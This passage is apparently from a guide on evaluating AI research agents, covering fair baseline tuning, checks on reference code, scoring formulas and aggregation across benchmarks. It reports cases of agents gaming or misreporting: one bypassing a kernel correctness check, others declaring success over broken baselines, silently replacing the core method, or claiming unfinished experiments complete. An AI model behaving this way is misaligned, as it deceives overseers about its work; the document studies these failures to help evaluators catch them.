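The ranges also look too narrow. For 10 of the 13 tuned baselines, at least one chosen value was at the edge of its list. PUCT's 5.0 was the highest of the five values tried, and four other methods got the lowest exploration constant, 0.25. When the best value is at the edge, a better one may lie beyond it. Li and colleagues explain that with only 50 milliseconds per move, wide exploration wastes simulations. That makes it quite likely that an even more extreme setting would have done better. Trying 10 and 20 for PUCT would have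 taken little compute compared with the rest of the project.

One of the discovered algorithms also adjusts its exploration to the game, exploring more when there are many legal moves or hidden information. PUCT had to use a single constant for all the games. A stricter test would have given PUCT a few tuned constants for adjusting its exploration in a similar way, to see whether the gain came from the new algorithm's structure or from having more numbers to adjust. The two self-adjusting baselines partly address this, and the new algorithms ranked above each of them in about 72% of the held-out games.

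### How to tune the reference

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by following a fixed procedure, which should be in writing before anyone sees the agent's result.

1. Include a current reference as well as the one in the starting code. In the optimizer study, Muon and Soap were still faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, but they had no significant lead over NAdamW, a slight variation on AdamW that dates from 2016. A specialist can often name such a method in a minute.

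2. Count the agent's trials and give the reference the same number. Every run that returned a score to the agent counts, including the versions it threw away. If the agent attempted the task ten times and the evaluator reports the best attempt, the trials from all ten attempts count.

3. Compare the compute too. In the sentiment experiment, one trial took 1.6 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the network, so equal trials and equal time would give very different budgets. The safest choice is to let the reference have whichever budget is larger, because a win for the agent is then harder to dispute.

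4. State the search range for each setting, and widen it if the best value turns up at the edge. Each method needs its own values. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero, was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so a comparison that fixes it at 0.1 for both is unfair to Lion.

5. Run the trials to the end of training, or check that short trials give the same ranking. Wen and colleagues saw the order of optimizers change late in training, as the learning rate fell. The evaluator should also pick settings by validation score alone and save the test data for the final comparison.

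6. Give the reference to the agent. A second copy of the agent gets the same time, compute and tools, with instructions to find the best settings for the reference without changing the method.

The last step takes the most resources, roughly doubling what the evaluation needs, but it accounts for how well the trials are used, which counting them does not. Unlike a random search, an agent reads error messages, notices when a run has started to go wrong and stops wasting trials on bad regions of the search space. If the agent tunes its own method and a random search tunes the reference, part of the agent's lead may come from better tuning. Having the agent tune both mostly cancels out that advantage.

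Somebody then has to decide which changes count as settings. Chi and colleagues define a setting as a number that the training algorithm takes as given, whereas a change of method rewrites the algorithm itself, for instance the quantity it minimises. By that definition, the second copy of the agent may change the learning rate of the bird classifier but may not add parameter averaging. The evaluator has to read the code to check, because an agent told to raise a score may well add the averaging anyway.

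This is harder for large models, because 100 full training runs may cost more than anyone will pay. Wen and colleagues tuned thoroughly on small models, fitted a formula for how the best settings change with model size and amount of data, and used it to predict the settings for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. To check the predictions, they ran one full search at that size, for AdamW. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best the search found, which is about the smallest difference they were willing to count as an improvement. Nobody knows yet whether such predictions hold for much larger models or for other kinds of settings, but using them is far better than leaving the reference at its published values.

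### Methods that need little tuning

Equal tuning budgets can be unfair to a method that works well with little tuning. Logistic regression was the better choice for anyone who could run only a few trials, and its results varied less than the network's at every budget. An evaluator who gives both methods 50 trials and reports only each one's best score hides this advantage. An agent that invented a method with nothing to tune would then get no credit for saving its users that work.

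The remedy is to publish the whole curve of expected best score against number of tuning trials for both methods, so that readers can compare them at the budget they have. A method that needs little tuning is ahead at small budgets, even if it falls behind at larger ones. The claim then becomes "better with up to ten trials", which is more useful to readers than "better".

The left of the graph can be misleading for an agent's method. The settings submitted with the method look like defaults, but the agent may have found them on its ninetieth attempt. If so, the score from a single run with those settings reflects a long search and doesn't show that the method is easy to tune. To test that, the evaluator has to draw settings at random for both methods, or move both to a task that neither was tuned on, as Li and colleagues did with their held-out games.

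A more difficult objection is that the same tuning budget is never really equal for two methods. If each setting has five possible values, five trials cover every option for a method with one setting, but only five of the 625 combinations for a method with four. An old method also benefits because people have learned over the years which ranges are worth searching. Dodge and colleagues concede that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair, and they ask mainly that researchers report what they did.

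An unequal comparison can still settle a claimed win in one direction. If the agent's method wins with fewer trials than the reference had, tuning it more can't reverse the result. A win with more trials is ambiguous, because the cause could be the method, the budget or both. The evaluator should therefore be generous to the reference when it is unclear what counts as equal.

The reference's curve also helps show whether the budget was large enough. Suppose the bird evaluator doubles the number of trials from 100 to 200 and the reference gains only 0.05 points. The agent's lead of half a point would probably survive any realistic amount of further tuning. If the reference gains 0.3 points instead, further tuning might erase the lead, and the evaluator can claim only that the agent's method was better after 200 trials.

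## Checking that the reference code and its libraries were used correctly

Tuning can't correct a mistake in how the reference code is used. Suppose the network in the bird example expects pixel values between 0 and 1, but the evaluator's script passes it values between 0 and 255. The program runs without reporting an error. A hundred tuning trials find the best settings for the wrong input, and the classifier reaches perhaps 76%, so the agent's 82.0% looks like a major advance.

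Three faults can produce a false win of this sort:

- The evaluator sets up the reference wrongly, often by misusing a library.
- The agent runs the reference itself, does it badly, and then beats its own bad run.
- The agent's code doesn't carry out the method that its write-up names.

Running the reference code badly makes the old method's score too low, whoever runs it. When code doesn't match its description, the score may be correct for that code, but it is attributed to a method that nobody ran.

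### Mistakes that raise no error message

| Mistake | What happens |
|---|---|
| Unsuitable defaults | A library's default settings suit a typical problem, and the evaluator's problem isn't typical. |
| Missing preprocessing | The script skips a step the method relies on, such as scaling the inputs. |
| Wrong prompt template or decoding settings | A language model gets its question in an unfamiliar format, or runs out of tokens before it finishes answering. The scoring script marks good reasoning as wrong. |
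| Wrong solver tolerance | A numerical solver stops when its estimated error falls below a tolerance. If the tolerance is too loose, the answer is poor. If it is stricter than the rival's, the solver wastes time. |
| Slow numerical precision | The reference computes with 32-bit numbers while its rival uses 16-bit ones, which graphics processors handle much faster. |
| Faulty timing | A program hands work to the graphics processor and carries on without waiting. A timer that stops too early measures only the hand-over. |

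People made these mistakes long before agents did. GRU4Rec is a method for recommending the next item to someone browsing a website. Its original code used Theano, a library that later fell out of use, so other programmers rewrote the method for newer libraries. Balázs Hidasi, who created GRU4Rec, and Ádám Czapp compared six of these versions with the original on five public datasets in *The Effect of Third Party Implementations on Reproducibility* (2023). They found missing features and bugs, and some versions lost most of the original's accuracy. A researcher who beat one of the faulty versions may therefore not have beaten GRU4Rec itself. Hidasi has an interest in his own method looking good, but anyone can check the comparison by running the programs side by side.

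In 2025, many papers reported new reinforcement learning recipes that made small language models much better at mathematics. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) compared the scores several of these papers gave for models before this training with scores published elsewhere for the same models. The papers' scores were often lower, which made the gains look larger than they were.

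The prompt and the answer format alone can greatly affect a model's score. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on a single problem, and its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. They calculated that only 8.6 points of the rise went beyond correcting the format of the answers. The other 29 points came from the model learning to present its answers in a form that the scoring script could read, and a better prompt might have gained many of them without any training.

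### Contests over speed

Agents also compete with human programmers to make code faster. In these comparisons, the reference code can give correct answers but still be a poor baseline because of its numerical precision or the way it is timed. Much of this work involves kernels, which are small programs that perform one operation on a graphics processor, such as multiplying two matrices. PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library, includes kernels written by specialists. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) has 250 tasks in which a language model receives PyTorch code and tries to write a faster version whose output matches within a tolerance.

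In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced an agent called the AI CUDA Engineer and said its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations. Within days, outside engineers retimed some of the kernels and found that one with a huge reported speed-up was about three times slower than PyTorch. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a way around the correctness check. This is a different problem from running the reference badly, but retiming the two programs was enough to expose it.

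A group at Stanford published more careful results that May. Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang, in *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn't Mean to Publish (Yet)*, gave each kernel's speed as a percentage of PyTorch's:

| Operation | Precision | Speed relative to PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 32-bit | 484.4% |
| Convolution | 32-bit | 179.9% |
| Matrix multiplication | 32-bit | 101.3% |
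| Matrix multiplication | 16-bit | 52% |
| Attention | 16-bit | 9% |

The wins are all at 32 bits. The Stanford group pointed out that modern machine learning uses 32-bit arithmetic less, so engineers have put less work into those kernels than into 16-bit ones. At 16 bits, the generated kernels lost badly. The winning convolution also did its main multiplication in 16-bit numbers, which the rules allowed because the output only had to match to within 0.01. A PyTorch user who could accept that error would have switched to lower precision too, so the evaluator should also time PyTorch at lower precision.

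Libraries for scientific computing raise the same issue. *AlgoTune* (Press and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on speeding up 154 numerical programs whose reference versions call standard libraries such as SciPy and CVXPY. The agent tested in the paper made them 1.72 times as fast on average. CVXPY lets a user describe an optimisation problem in notation close to ordinary algebra, then translates it for a solver. The translation takes time, so an agent can beat the reference by calling a solver directly, without finding a better algorithm. Press and colleagues found that the models tended to make surface-level optimisations rather than devise new algorithms. Such speed-ups are real and useful, but they are measured against code that uses the library in the most convenient way, which an expert who needed speed wouldn't do.

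### A reference at half strength

Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *RLDiscover*, started the same search from two versions of one method, so their results show how much a weak reference can inflate a win. Their system uses a language model to rewrite parts of a reinforcement-learning program, trains the rewritten programs, and keeps the best. The programs they tried to improve included soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for controlling simulated robots.

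They first started from their own implementation of SAC. They then started again from public implementations by other people, with the same network size and settings. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the public version came from CleanRL, a collection of reinforcement-learning programs that researchers often use as references. The scores are total reward, averaged over three seeds:

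| Starting program | Before the search | After the search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' own SAC | 5,094 | 9,054 | 77.7% |
| CleanRL's SAC | 11,002 | 11,065 | 0.6% |

The search added almost 4,000 points to the weaker program, which still ended about 2,000 below CleanRL's untouched code. The second row suggests that the language model mostly repaired, or compensated for, whatever was holding the weaker program back. The 0.6% gain is only a quarter of the variation between seeds. Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that the model had made SAC much better.

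The pattern is less consistent on the other tasks. Over nine locomotion tasks, the median gain was 20.1% when the search started from their own code and 2.6% when it started from the public code. Six of the nine gains over public code were smaller than the variation between seeds. But on Ant, a four-legged robot, the search gained only 1.4% from their own code and 27.3% from CleanRL's, so a stronger starting point doesn't always leave less room for improvement. On five of the nine tasks, including Walker2d, the program evolved from their own code also beat the public version. Public code isn't always better to begin with, since CleanRL's SAC started slightly behind theirs on Hopper, a one-legged robot.

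Li and colleagues deserve credit for running the second comparison and reporting how small the gains were, but they ran it only for SAC. Their largest median gain, 83.6%, is for PPO, another standard method. The reference for PPO was their own code, with settings carried over from SAC without adjustment, and they acknowledge that the resulting scores are lower than proper tuning would give.

Some of their references barely worked. On a task where a robot arm pushes an object, the SAC program scored 5.0 before the search and 1,825 after it, a 363-fold improvement. The ratio is so large because the starting score was close to zero. The evolved program's score also varied between seeds by more than its average. In MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the reference failed to reach the goal with any of ten seeds, while the evolved program reached it with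 eight. That is a real change in behaviour, but when a standard method gets the worst possible score, the evaluator should find out why before counting anything as a win over it.

### DALE and STREME

Misuse is harder to recognise when the reference runs properly and scores reasonably well. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had a language-model agent write DALE, a program that finds motifs in DNA, which are short patterns where a particular protein tends to attach. DALE takes stretches of DNA to which the protein was attached in an experiment and looks for the pattern they share. Smith compared it with STREME, the default tool for this task in the widely used MEME Suite.

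For each of 132 proteins, the test uses each program's best motif to tell real binding sequences from shuffled copies of them. The score is the chance that a real sequence ranks above a shuffled one, so random guessing would score about 0.5. DALE averaged 0.842 and STREME averaged 0.803. DALE scored higher on 88 of the 132 proteins and took 0.30 seconds per protein, compared with 3.26 seconds for STREME.

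Smith took several sensible precautions. He scored both programs' motifs with the same code. He compiled STREME at the same optimisation level as DALE and checked on 23 proteins that his build ran as fast as the official version. When he left out the 15 proteins used to give the agent feedback during development, the lead stayed at 0.040.

He ran STREME 5.5.5 in DNA mode, allowed motifs 6 to 17 letters long, the same range DALE had, and otherwise kept the defaults. So this isn't obviously misuse, but three things need a closer look.

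The first is that the benchmark doesn't reproduce the published ranking of the older tools. *STREME*, the 2021 paper that introduced the program, reports that it is more accurate than MEME, an older tool from the same package. In a second test by Smith, with 53 proteins and random stretches of the human genome in place of shuffled copies, the order was the other way round:

| Program | Score |
|---|---|
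| DALE | 0.891 |
| MEME | 0.881 |
| STREME | 0.863 |

DALE's lead over the best older tool is then 0.010, about a third of its lead over STREME. The reversal doesn't prove that anyone ran STREME badly. STREME's developer used a different test, comparing motifs with known ones from laboratory measurements. The program was also built to handle hundreds of thousands of sequences, whereas Smith's datasets have about 200 each. STREME can take a second set of sequences in which the motif should be rare. Smith's listed settings don't include one, and without it STREME makes its own by shuffling the input, which suits the shuffled test better than the genome test. DALE doesn't use a second set, so the comparison was even in that respect, but a biologist who had genome sequences would probably have given them to STREME.

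Smith also compared the programs' motifs for 119 proteins with JASPAR, a database of known motifs. On the strictest measure, STREME's top motif was a close match for 62% of the proteins and DALE's for 50%. On the loosest, whether a motif matched anything in the database, DALE led by 94% to 87%. A biologist who wants to know where a protein binds might reasonably prefer STREME.

Smith attributes the 62% to STREME's tendency to find wider motifs, which overlap more with the database entries. He may be right, but in a feedback report from DALE's development, the agent's program chose the wider motif for the protein SP1, with a width of 17 to STREME's 7. Smith also attributes some of STREME's wins to its "default width range", although his settings replaced that default. The exact commands and the widths of the final motifs would settle both points.

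For now, the result supports only the claim that DALE's top motif separates binding sequences from other DNA better than STREME's does, on small datasets and with STREME close to its defaults. On the strictest measure of finding the true motif, DALE is not better than STREME.

### When the agent runs the reference

In all of these cases, a person chose and ran the reference. We have less reason to trust the result if the agent chooses and runs it, because an agent trying to show that its new method is better can stop debugging the old one as soon as it produces a number.

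Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts to have agents turn a machine-learning idea into a finished paper. Three failed. At one point a baseline scored less than a tenth of its published value, and the agent went on to declare success. An evaluation agent missed such failures partly because it read the coding agent's summaries instead of the raw logs.

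The coding agent also tended to rely on what it remembered instead of following its instructions. It was told to search for the latest version of a library for the card game Hanabi, but it installed a version it already knew without searching. For HarmBench, a dataset of harmful requests, it ignored instructions about the dataset's particular fields and loaded columns with the usual names. Either mistake could make a reference wrong without stopping the program. The agent used Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, which are now old models, and four attempts are too few to show how common the problem is.

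*Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives two more examples from an audit of agents that were reproducing published experiments. The first involved PEGASUS, a text-summarising model whose strength comes from pretraining. When the pretrained model failed to download, the agent trained the network from scratch, which would make any new method look good by comparison. In the second, the agent ran U-Net, a network that labels every pixel of an image, at a much smaller scale than the original experiment, and simpler networks beat it. The code was correct, but the experiment was too small for U-Net's advantage to appear.

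An agent's own run of the reference code is useful during development, but it shouldn't count in the final comparison. The evaluator has to run the reference separately, from code the agent couldn't edit.

### When the code isn't the method

One idea in Trehan and Chopra's study was to combine STORM, a model that learns to predict its surroundings, with a planner that searches a tree of possible futures, and to train the two together. Training was slow, and the agent ran into time limits with 1% of the steps done. It then dropped the tree search, which was the point of the experiment, and rewrote the program as a plain actor-critic, a standard design in which one network picks actions and another rates them. The agent described this as more efficient and in line with current research.

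Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift. They saw it most often in long training runs, where the coding agent treated a timeout as a bug and switched to something simpler. If the actor-critic had scored well, a write-up based on the original plan would have attributed the result to the tree search.

The audit by Yu and colleagues gives some idea of the frequency. It covers 30 attempts to reproduce experiments in 12 areas of machine learning. By their measure, 93% of the runs executed robustly, but only 13 of the 30 were free of faults. The other 17 had at least one of these:

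| Fault | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| Left out part of the experiment while claiming to have completed it | 16 |
| Changed the training or data without reporting it | 6 |
| Replaced the core method with something trivial | 5 |
| Ran at so small a scale that the conclusion reversed | 4 |
| Saved correct numbers under the wrong names | 2 |

In five of 30 runs, the agent replaced the method itself. In one, the agent was supposed to build a system that finds relevant documents and then generates an answer from them. The generator wouldn't compile, so the agent used an exact string lookup instead. The lookup reached the expected scores without any training, so a check of the score alone would have passed it.

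These counts come from software that Yu and colleagues built. A run counts as clean if it passes the software's checks, even if it has faults the software can't detect. The tasks were also reproductions, where a published description specifies what the code should do. An agent that invents its own method has more freedom to describe whatever it ended up with, though it does nothing wrong by changing the plan if it discloses the change.

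A change made to fit the hardware can be acceptable. If a program runs out of memory, the agent can process fewer images at a time and add up the gradients before each update, which leaves the method nearly intact. Shrinking the images from 256 to 64 pixels on each side would also solve the memory problem, but it would make this a different experiment.

### The checks, in order

The evaluator can find most of these faults with five checks. The early checks require little knowledge of the code, and the last requires the most expertise.

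1. Reproduce the published number. The evaluator runs the reference on the original paper's own task before moving to the agent's. Yu and colleagues turn this into two conditions. Write m for the reproduced score of the method and b for that of its baseline, with m\* and b\* for the published scores. The reproduction passes if

   sign(m − b) = sign(m\* − b\*) and |m − m\*| / |m\*| ≤ ε

The method has to beat the baseline if it did so in the paper, and its score has to be within a chosen fraction ε of the published one. With ε at 2%, the bird classifier passes because its score of 80.9% has a relative difference of 1.1% from the published 80.0%. If even the original code doesn't reproduce the published score, the paper may be at fault, and the evaluator should report both scores.

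2. Compare with the authors' code. A rewritten reference and the original should get the same data, settings and starting parameters, and should then produce nearly the same output. Comparing the first training step is often enough to find a bug, because the two programs haven't had time to drift apart by chance. If the original no longer runs, a well-used public version is the next best choice. For HalfCheetah, this check would have shown a factor of two before any search began.

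3. Vary the defaults. Unlike in tuning, the evaluator is only looking for a switch in the wrong position, such as the prompt template, the precision, the solver tolerance or the scaling of the inputs. A few runs are enough. If changing one default moves the reference by more than the agent's lead, the claimed win depends on that default, and somebody has to justify it. For STREME, the obvious candidates are the background model and the second set of sequences.

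4. Test on a case with a known answer. For a motif finder, the evaluator can plant a pattern in random DNA and see whether the program recovers it. A classifier should be able to memorise 20 photographs, and one that can't is probably getting the wrong input or the wrong labels. Timing has a known limit as well. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns in the ordinary way takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion. A processor with a peak of 100 trillion operations per second needs at least 1.4 milliseconds for that, so a timer that shows 0.02 milliseconds has measured the hand-over and not the multiplication.

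5. Read the calls. Someone who knows the library goes through every line that uses it, with the documentation for the installed version open, and prints the settings that actually reach the library. The same person then takes the agent's write-up, lists the components it names, and finds the line that carries out each one.

Audit software by Yu and colleagues can help with the reading. It starts from a written list of the parts a method must have. It then compares the numbers with the published ones, uses a model to judge whether the code and logs fit the paper's claims, and compares the program's structure with the original's. Yu and colleagues switched off each check in turn while agents worked under the software's supervision. The full version averaged 44.2 on their quality score. The average fell by 0.7 points without the numerical check, 1.6 without the structural check, and 5.5 without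 the model's check. The ranking is plausible, since an agent that takes a shortcut can still produce a believable number, but the score is their own and the smaller differences may be noise.

A structural check can also miss a program that contains a tree-search module, and even calls it, but ignores what it returns. To rule that out, the evaluator can replace the module's output with random numbers and run the program again. If the score stays the same, the program wasn't using the output.

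## Turning the comparison into a score

After tuning and checking the reference, the evaluator has two test scores and has to say how far apart they are. Suppose the starting code scores 90 out of 100, the reference method 98.0 and the agent's method 98.5. The evaluator could correctly report a gain of 0.5%, by comparing the two methods' scores, or 25%, by comparing how far each falls short of 100.

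### One result, several scores

In the table, a is the agent's score, r is the reference's, s is the starting code's, w is the worst score anyone got (here also 90), and m is the maximum.

| Score | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in points | a − r | 0.5 points |
| Relative gain | (a − r) / r | 0.5% |
| Error reduction | (a − r) / (m − r) | 25% |
| Gap closed | (a − s) / (r − s) | 1.06 |
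| Logarithmic score | log[(m − w) / (m − a)] / log[(m − w) / (m − r)] | 1.18 |
| Speed-up ratio | reference's running time / agent's running time | 1.5, if the times are 60 and 40 minutes |

The formulas differ mainly in their anchors, the fixed scores that set the scale. The difference in points uses only one anchor, the reference score, and is the hardest to misread. But half a point of accuracy isn't comparable to half a point of perplexity, so an evaluator can't average these differences across tasks with different metrics.

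A relative gain also depends on whether the paper counts right or wrong answers. A rise in accuracy from 98.0% to 98.5% is a relative gain of about 0.5%, but the same result is a fall in error from 2.0% to 1.5%, a relative change of 25%. An author who wants a large number can count errors when accuracy is high and correct answers when it is low.

Error reduction is often the better measure near the top of a scale, because a user of the agent's method meets a quarter fewer mistakes. However, calculating it requires knowing the highest achievable score, which may be lower than it looks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) explains in a footnote that benchmarks often level off below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or have no solution. If such faults put the real maximum at 99, the agent has removed half of the avoidable errors instead of a quarter.

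Gap closed measures the agent's progress from a lower anchor to an upper one. A value of 1.06 means the agent covered the whole distance from the starting code to the reference and another 6% of it. Any value above 1 is a win wherever the lower anchor lies, but the lower anchor affects how far above 1 the value is. The same agent would get 1.5 if the starting code had scored 97, and 1.01 if it had scored 50.

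The upper anchor doesn't have to be a human method. In research on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, the usual score is the "performance gap recovered":

(strong model trained by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

Anthropic gave this problem to a group of Claude agents, which recovered 97% of the gap. Two human researchers had recovered about 23%. Reaching the 100% ceiling would require the correct answers, and the human result is far below it, so a score under 1 can still be a large win. The researchers worked for about a week, while the agents worked for a total of 800 hours, perhaps ten times the researchers' combined hours. Anthropic also reports that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

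### The logarithmic score in AIRS-Bench

For the 20 tasks in AIRS-Bench, Lupidi and colleagues wanted a scale on which progress near the maximum counts for more. They first convert every raw score x to

φ(x) = −log₁₀ |x − m|

where m is the best possible score, such as 100% accuracy or an error of zero. The normalised score is then the gap closed, calculated on the converted values:

[φ(a) − φ(w)] / [φ(r) − φ(w)]

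Here r is the published best and w is the worst score that any agent got in any run. In the example, the agent is 1.5 points from the maximum, the published best is 2 and the worst run is 10. The converted values are −0.176, −0.301 and −1, so the score is 0.824 / 0.699, or 1.18. The formula in the first table is the same one with the logarithms combined, so only the ratios of the distances to the maximum matter. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy raises the score as much as going from 99% to 99.9%, since each step removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors.

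A perfect result has a distance of zero and therefore an infinite score on this scale. The lower anchor depends on which agents took part. If another agent submits a terrible program that scores 50, our agent's normalised score falls from 1.18 to 1.09, although neither its method nor the reference has changed. The normalised score of an agent that scored 95 rises from 0.43 to 0.72. Anyone comparing normalised scores from two papers therefore has to check that both used the same worst scores.

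Lupidi and colleagues count a failed run as 0, the same as the worst valid run. An agent that matches the published best in half its runs and crashes in the other half therefore averages 0.5, the same as an agent that scores 95.5 in every run of our example. The average doesn't distinguish these two agents, though most people would want to know which one they had.

In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used the same scale to test a component that predicts which of an agent's candidate programs is worth running. Their agent averaged 0.684 without the component and 0.729 with the best version of it, a relative gain of 6.6%. They also measured a ceiling by running every candidate at each step and keeping the one with the best validation score, without counting the extra time against the agent. The ceiling was 0.748, so the component achieved 70% of the gain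 possible from better choices of this kind. It also let the agent reach in about 15 hours the score that had taken 24 hours without it. The time saved is probably the most useful of these figures for someone paying for graphics processors.

### RE-Bench and the effect of time

METR's RE-Bench, published in November 2024, scored human experts and agents on the same gap-closed scale. It has seven machine-learning engineering tasks, such as speeding up a training script or repairing a language model with scrambled word representations. Each task comes with a working but weak starting solution, which scores 0. METR's strong reference solution scores 1. For tasks that measure running time, METR first took the logarithm of the time, so that each halving earns the same credit.

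Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They improved on the starting solution in 82% of the attempts and matched or passed the reference in 24%. A score of 1 is therefore well above what a typical expert achieved in that time, and an agent that scored 0.8 might have beaten most of the experts.

METR compared these attempts with agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, among the best models of the time, at several time budgets:

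| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

The ranking changed because the agents started faster but then improved more slowly than the experts. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, so they had results while most experts were still getting to know the code. After that, the agents often tried variations on an idea they already had, while the experts learned more from their failed experiments and kept improving.

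Each budget is a total over separate attempts, and METR kept the best attempt. The experts' 32-hour score is the best of four eight-hour attempts, so it doesn't show what one person could do in 32 hours. The agents tended to do better with many short attempts than with a single long one. According to the introduction to *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Neev Parikh of METR, keeping the best of several independent runs helped the agents considerably, though not enough to reach the top human experts. Some of that improvement comes simply from having more trials.

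In METR's RE-Bench, agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but that lead did not hold with more time. A score from a timed contest means little without its time budget, and a curve of score against time is more informative than a single score.

These results are now history, since both models are about two years old. METR has moved the RE-Bench tasks into a larger collection, which METR (2026) expanded from 170 to 228 tasks in January. It reports a time horizon for each model in place of an average score. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, with the time each task takes a person on the horizontal axis. The curve has roughly this form:

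P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the 50% horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. This makes it possible to compare models on tasks of very different lengths. But the fit needs a pass or a fail for every attempt, so it discards how good a successful solution was. RE-Bench's original scale kept that information.

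The horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the collection. This made little difference for most models, but the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, mainly because it had done so well on RE-Bench. METR now warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was already "at least" 16 hours this spring, so this scale also can't measure the newest models reliably.

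### Why a slow starting program inflates a speed-up

Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up the training code for a small AI model as much as possible. The code must still pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. According to Anthropic, a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

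A reader could easily take "52 times" as a measure of how much Claude improves on good engineering. The ratio is only that large because the starting code left so much to fix. Suppose the original program takes 104 minutes, a skilled person's version takes 26 and Claude's takes 2. (The minutes are invented, but the ratios are Anthropic's.) If the test had begun with the person's version and Claude had ended up with the same final program, the result would look like this:

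| Starting program | Time before | Time after Claude's work | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 104 minutes | 2 minutes | 52 |
| The skilled person's version | 26 minutes | 2 minutes | 13 |

Claude's program is equally fast in both rows. An evaluator could raise the ratio further, even to 500, by making the original code slower.

Anthropic makes the same point in a footnote. It advises readers to ignore the absolute multiple, which isn't a real-world training speed-up either, and to compare models with each other and with the skilled person on the same task. That is sound advice, because the starting time cancels out of such a comparison. Mythos Preview's program is about 13 times as fast as the one the person produced in four to eight hours. We don't know what the person would have reached in a week, and RE-Bench showed that extra time can matter a lot. The test also includes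 no published method, so the 52 can't support a claim to have beaten one.

Ratios also exaggerate the practical value of the later gains. In the invented example, the first factor of 4 saves 78 minutes and the remaining factor of 13 saves only 24. Those 24 minutes will hardly matter to someone who runs the program once, but very much to someone who runs it ten thousand times.

### From one task to many

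Benchmarks have many tasks, and readers want one number. Here are three imaginary agents on ten tasks each, with their relative gains over the reference:

| Agent | Gains on the ten tasks | Mean | Median | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% on nine tasks, 240% on one | 24.9% | 1% | 10 of 10 |
| B | 10% on every task | 10% | 10% | 10 of 10 |
| C | 1% on six tasks, −30% on four | −11.4% | 1% | 6 of 10 |

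A has by far the best mean, although B did better on nine of the ten tasks. A's 240% improvement may not be much of an achievement if the reference scored close to zero, as it did for the robot arm in *RLDiscover*. A rise from 5 to 17 is a 240% improvement, and one such task can outweigh all the others in an average.

The median avoids this problem, but it can miss large gains and losses. It is 1% for both A and C, yet nobody would want C, which makes four tasks much worse. It would also stay at 1% if A's big gain were a real breakthrough. Win counts ignore the size of every gain and loss, so they can't distinguish A from B, and many of A's 1% wins might be luck.

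Reporting the median alongside the mean at least helps readers notice when a few very large gains may have raised the mean. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean gain of 25.2% and a median of 7.7% for its agent's successful attempts, which suggests that this happened.

The geometric mean, which multiplies n ratios and takes the nth root, is a better average for speed-ups than the ordinary mean. Suppose a new program runs twice as fast as the old one on one task and half as fast on another. The ordinary mean of its speed-ups, 2 and 0.5, is 1.25. The old program's speed-ups over the new one are 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, so each program seems to be 25% faster than the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases, which means no overall difference. For a user with a fixed set of jobs, total running time is better still. If the two jobs took 10 minutes each on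 the old program, they take 5 and 20 minutes on the new one, so the total rises from 20 minutes to 25.

Some evaluators avoid averaging scores at all and count who beats whom. Lupidi and colleagues use Elo ratings, which come from chess, and enter the published best scores as one more player. The difference between two ratings R gives the chance that the first player has the better score on a task:

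P(first beats second) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁) / 400))

The published best had a rating of 1,674 and the top agent 1,146, which implies that the published score would beat the agent's about 95% of the time. Foster and colleagues report a "probability of improvement", the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of another on a randomly chosen task. A value of 0.5 means no difference. Both measures work well across tasks with different metrics, and one very large gain can't distort either of them, but like a win count, they don't reflect the size of each win.

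The choice of measure can determine which agent ranks first. In AIRS-Bench, an agent based on gpt-oss-120b had the highest normalised score, one based on o3-mini had the highest Elo rating, and one based on CWM submitted valid results most often. The first two agents were close on both normalised score and Elo rating, so neither is a clear winner.

### Failed runs and what to report

The evaluator has to decide how to count crashed runs before averaging the scores. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a task where the starting code scores 60. Six attempts finish, with an average of 80, and four crash without producing a result. The agent's score is 80 if the evaluator drops the failures and 48 if they count as zero. It is 72 if each failure counts as 60, which is reasonable when a user could keep the starting code. Any of the three choices can be defended, but a reader who sees only the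 80 can't tell that four of the ten runs failed.

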